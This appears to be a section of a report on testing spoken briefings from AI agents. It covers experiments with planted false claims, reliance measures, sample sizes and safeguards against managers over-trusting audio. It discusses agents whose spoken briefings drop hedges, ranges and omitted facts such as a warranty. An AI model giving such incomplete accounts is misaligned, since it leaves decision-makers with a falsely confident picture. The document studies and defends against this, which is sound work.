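A company can make its own test from the supplier briefing. It records the script twice, once with a slow, stressed "probably" and once with a hurried one, then asks people and the AI judge how certain each recording sounds. The judge should also rate the transcript alone. If people hear a difference but the judge gives the transcript and both recordings the same score, the judge isn't a useful check on tone.

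### When there is no script

For models that speak without a script, the EVA-Bench judge checks only whether names, figures and similar details match what the user said or what the system looked up. It skips turns that contain no such details. The three systems of this kind got 97.7% to 99.6% of the remaining turns right. Those scores aren't comparable with the 91.3% to 98.9% for systems that read out a text, because for those systems the judge checked every word.

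For a briefing from such a model, the checker can use the agent's written answer in place of the script. The checker should compare claims rather than exact words, as in the scoring of podcast scripts. In the earlier example, where "probably 8 to 12 percent, on three of five quotes" becomes "around ten", the checker should record three losses: the word "probably", the range and the number of quotes. The checker should also look for anything added in the spoken version.

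Testing requires several recordings of the same briefing, because the model may phrase each one differently. Bogavelli and colleagues ran every scenario five times. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 passed the accuracy test at least once in 71% of scenarios, but its estimated chance of passing all five times averaged 28%. The test also covered completing the task and following policy, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean the model misspoke.

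Bogavelli and colleagues also score conciseness, and they count hedging beyond what the context requires as a fault. A company that selects a system for brevity should make sure it still includes important hedges.

All these checks start from the script or the agent's answer. If the script is just "Supplier B is about ten percent cheaper", a perfect reading passes every audio check, but the listener doesn't hear about the warranty.

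### An experiment that separates voice from compression

Testing listeners requires a comparison that doesn't change the words and the delivery together. A company could randomly assign managers to five groups:

- full wording, read
- full wording, heard
- short wording, read
- short wording, heard
- short wording, heard with a transcript on the screen

The full wording includes the qualifications, and the short wording leaves them out. Each comparison then answers a different question.

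| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Short text and full text | Effect of compression |
| Full speech and full text | Effect of voice when the qualifications are present |
| Short speech and short text | Effect of voice when they are missing |
| Short speech with and without a transcript | Effect of the transcript |
| Short speech and full text | Effect of replacing the written report with a short briefing |

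A company faces the last comparison in practice, and the others help explain its result. If voice matters mainly when the qualifications are missing, the company can keep the audio and add them back.

Every group should have the same links to the agent's report and the original quotes. If only the readers had links, the experiment couldn't separate the effect of voice from the effect of losing the sources. Listeners should be able to pause and replay if the real product allows it. Using several voices would keep one unusually persuasive voice from skewing the results.

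The researchers then plant errors in the briefings. For instance, a briefing could claim that B's price includes delivery when the quote excludes it. Half the managers in each group should get the correct version and half the false one. Otherwise, a difference in how managers respond to true and false claims could mean only that some claims were harder to judge.

Some errors should be detectable from the briefing alone, such as two conflicting prices, while others should require opening a source. Omissions need a separate measure, because managers can't reject a claim that the briefing never makes. If the briefing leaves out the warranty, for example, researchers could count how many managers ask about it before signing.

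For each claim, they would record:

- whether the manager acts on it, rejects it or asks for a check
- which sources the manager opens
- how long the decision takes
- how confident the manager is, from 0 to 100%

A short questionnaire at the end would measure trust. Because the researchers know which claims are correct, they can use the confidence ratings to test calibration directly.

Planting many errors gives more data but could make managers suspicious. If half the claims are wrong, managers may check far more than they would at work. A low error rate is more realistic but requires more people or more briefings.

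### An invented result

Suppose the experiment produces these figures for two groups that got the same words:

| Measure | Readers | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Accept right claims | 80% | 85% |
| Accept wrong claims | 30% | 45% |
| Gap between right and wrong | 50 points | 40 points |
| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.0 | 5.2 |

Unwarranted reliance has risen by 15 percentage points, although the trust scores show little change. Listeners are also worse at telling right claims from wrong ones, since the gap between their reliance on each has shrunk from 50 to 40 points.

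Even so, speech may not lead to worse decisions overall, because listeners also accept more right claims. If q is the share of claims that are right, and every mistake costs the same, listeners and readers do equally well when:

q × 0.05 = (1 − q) × 0.15, which gives q = 0.75

When the agent is right more than 75% of the time, listeners make more correct decisions. This threshold is higher if accepting a wrong claim costs more than rejecting a right one, and it rises to about 82% with the earlier figures of a $60,000 loss and a $40,000 saving. A company therefore needs to know how often its agent is right and what a mistake costs before deciding whether this result is a reason to stop using audio.

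### How many people it takes

Detecting a difference between 30% and 45% takes about 160 people per group if each judges one wrong claim. This gives an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level:

7.85 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 160

The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. Five groups would need 800 people. Detecting the smaller difference in correct claims, 80% versus 85%, would take about 900 people per group, so an experiment large enough to detect the harm from speech could easily miss the benefit.

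Showing that the effect of voice depends on the wording also takes more people. If voice raised acceptance of wrong claims by 15 points more with the short wording than with the full wording, a study would need roughly 320 people per group to detect the difference.

Having each manager judge several claims reduces the number of people. But someone who accepts one wrong claim is more likely to accept another, so six answers from one manager carry less information than one answer from each of six. If the correlation between a manager's answers is 0.3, six wrong claims each would require about 67 managers per group:

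160 × (1 + 5 × 0.3) ÷ 6 ≈ 67

That is still 335 managers in all. Students or online workers would be easier to recruit, and most researchers use them. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, and 20 used novices. A company could run a large experiment with the public to choose the most promising version, then test that version in a smaller experiment with its own managers.

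### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers call reliance appropriate when people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice, but they measure it in different ways. The simplest measures ignore whether the advice was correct. One is the agreement fraction, the share of decisions that match the AI's. If half the claims in the invented experiment were wrong, this fraction would be 55% for readers and 65% for listeners, but it wouldn't show whether the increase was good or bad. Another is the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer.

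For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people move toward the AI's answer. If a manager first guesses that option B is 4% cheaper, hears "ten percent" in the briefing and settles on 7%, the manager has moved halfway, a weight of 0.5. This measure would be useful for testing ranges and hedges, because a manager should move less when the evidence is weak.

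Raees and Papangelis compare three approaches that account for correctness. The traditional view uses only the final decision, counting acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance and rejection of right advice as under-reliance. The appropriateness view also uses the answer the person gave before receiving the advice. The dominance view uses that first answer too, but labels every combination of first answer, advice and final decision as beneficial or detrimental.

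The first answer can change the interpretation considerably. Here are 100 readers and 100 listeners who get the same wrong claim, with invented first answers that fit the rates above:

| First answer | Final decision | Readers | Listeners | Traditional view | Appropriateness view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 54 | 45 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | 6 | 15 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
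| Wrong | Wrong | 24 | 30 | Over-reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | 16 | 10 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |

The traditional view counts 45 listeners as over-reliant, but 30 of them already believed the error. The briefing changed the minds of only 15. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the two main measures in the appropriateness view. Relative self-reliance applies when the person starts out right and the AI is wrong:

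relative self-reliance = people who keep their right answer ÷ all who started with it

This is 54 ÷ 60, or 90%, for readers and 45 ÷ 60, or 75%, for listeners. Relative AI reliance is the share who switch to the right answer in the opposite case, when they start out wrong and the AI is right.

Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review recorded a first answer, at least in part. This method is hard to apply to briefings because a manager may have no opinion about supplier B until the agent reports. Asking for one beforehand could produce a guess and could make the manager think harder than usual. Randomly assigning managers to read or listen avoids much of the problem because both groups should start with similar beliefs. If the groups are large, a 15-point difference between them is unlikely to come from what they already believed.

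The main results should therefore be the acceptance rates for right and wrong claims, reported separately. Asking some of the managers for their answers before the briefing could then show whether it misleads people or just fails to correct them. Adding over-reliance and under-reliance together would hide that, in the invented result, one fell by 5 points while the other rose by 15. The total would show only a rise from 50 to 60 points.

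### Setting limits before the test

The medical framework by Hussein suggests how a company could combine tests of the recording and the listener. It has six areas:

- recognition of medically important speech
- preservation of the intended meaning
- fit with local medical practice
- recognition of danger and referral to a person
- the patient's understanding of the spoken answer and ability to act on it
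- governance

Evaluators define the intended use and which failures would be critical before testing. In Hussein's hypothetical example, a Somali-language system for following up with patients after surgery performs well on average but misses a warning sign, and that failure could be enough to block its use.

For the supplier briefing, critical failures could include naming the wrong supplier, dropping a negation and failing to mention the unread warranty file. Failing the briefing for any one of these is stricter than the EVA-Bench rule for speech, which passes a conversation if the voice gets at least 95% of the rated turns right. Under that rule, a long enough conversation could pass even if the voice got the supplier's name wrong.

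A strict rule still needs a large test. If 100 briefings contain no critical failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If 1,000 briefings contain none, that upper limit falls to about 0.3%.

The framework is untested and sets no universal thresholds, so passing a version of it would not prove that a briefing is safe. The amount of testing should depend on what people use the system for. *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* calls for randomized trials of voice agents that recommend treatments, but describes usability tests and similar studies as suitable for lower-risk work such as administration. A company could reasonably test briefings that lead to large purchases more thoroughly than briefings about the day's meetings.

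### Safeguards to compare

The same experiment can test safeguards by adding each one to the short spoken briefing and comparing it with the unchanged version.

| Safeguard | Version to test | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken hedges | State the reason for doubt, such as "on three of five quotes" | Managers may reject sound claims or ignore the hedge |
| Transcript with sources | Show the words, with a link beside each claim | Managers may feel reassured without opening the links |
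| Pause before approval | Delay the approval button and ask for one reason the claim could be wrong | Managers may type anything to get past it |

Evidence from other AI systems offers a rough guide to what might work. In the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice, improved appropriate reliance, but showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect. Each result comes from a single cited study, and neither shows what would happen with speech. The review also doesn't show that a silent delay would work as well as a question that directs the manager's attention to the evidence.

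An experiment on spoken hedges should include a briefing that hedges every claim equally. If that briefing works as well as one that hedges only the weak claims, managers are probably responding to an overall cautious tone and not using the hedges to decide which claims to check. The experiment should also test the transcript with and without links, because a transcript without links lets managers reread a claim but doesn't help them verify it.

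A useful safeguard should reduce acceptance of wrong claims more than acceptance of right ones. Suppose a pause reduces acceptance of wrong claims from 45% to 35%, but also reduces acceptance of right claims from 85% to 75%. The gap between the two rates is still 40 points, so managers accept fewer claims but are no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. If acceptance of right claims falls only to 83%, the gap grows to 48 points, and the pause is probably worth the time unless rejecting a right claim would do serious harm.

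A company can also test a safeguard that checks the briefing before the manager hears it. Jiang and colleagues required an AI to support important statements in a medical note with exact quotes from the transcript, and a program removed statements whose quotes didn't match. Under heavy steady noise, the share of unsafe notes fell from 40.4% to 33.5%. For a briefing, the program could check the quotes against the agent's report. But deleting a claim could create a new omission, so the briefing should tell the manager that the agent could not support that claim.

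Safeguards can also lose their effect with use. A manager may read the transcript carefully on the first day and stop opening it after two weeks of accurate briefings. A one-day experiment can't detect this, so after managers have used the system for several weeks, the company should repeat the test with new errors that the managers have no reason to expect.
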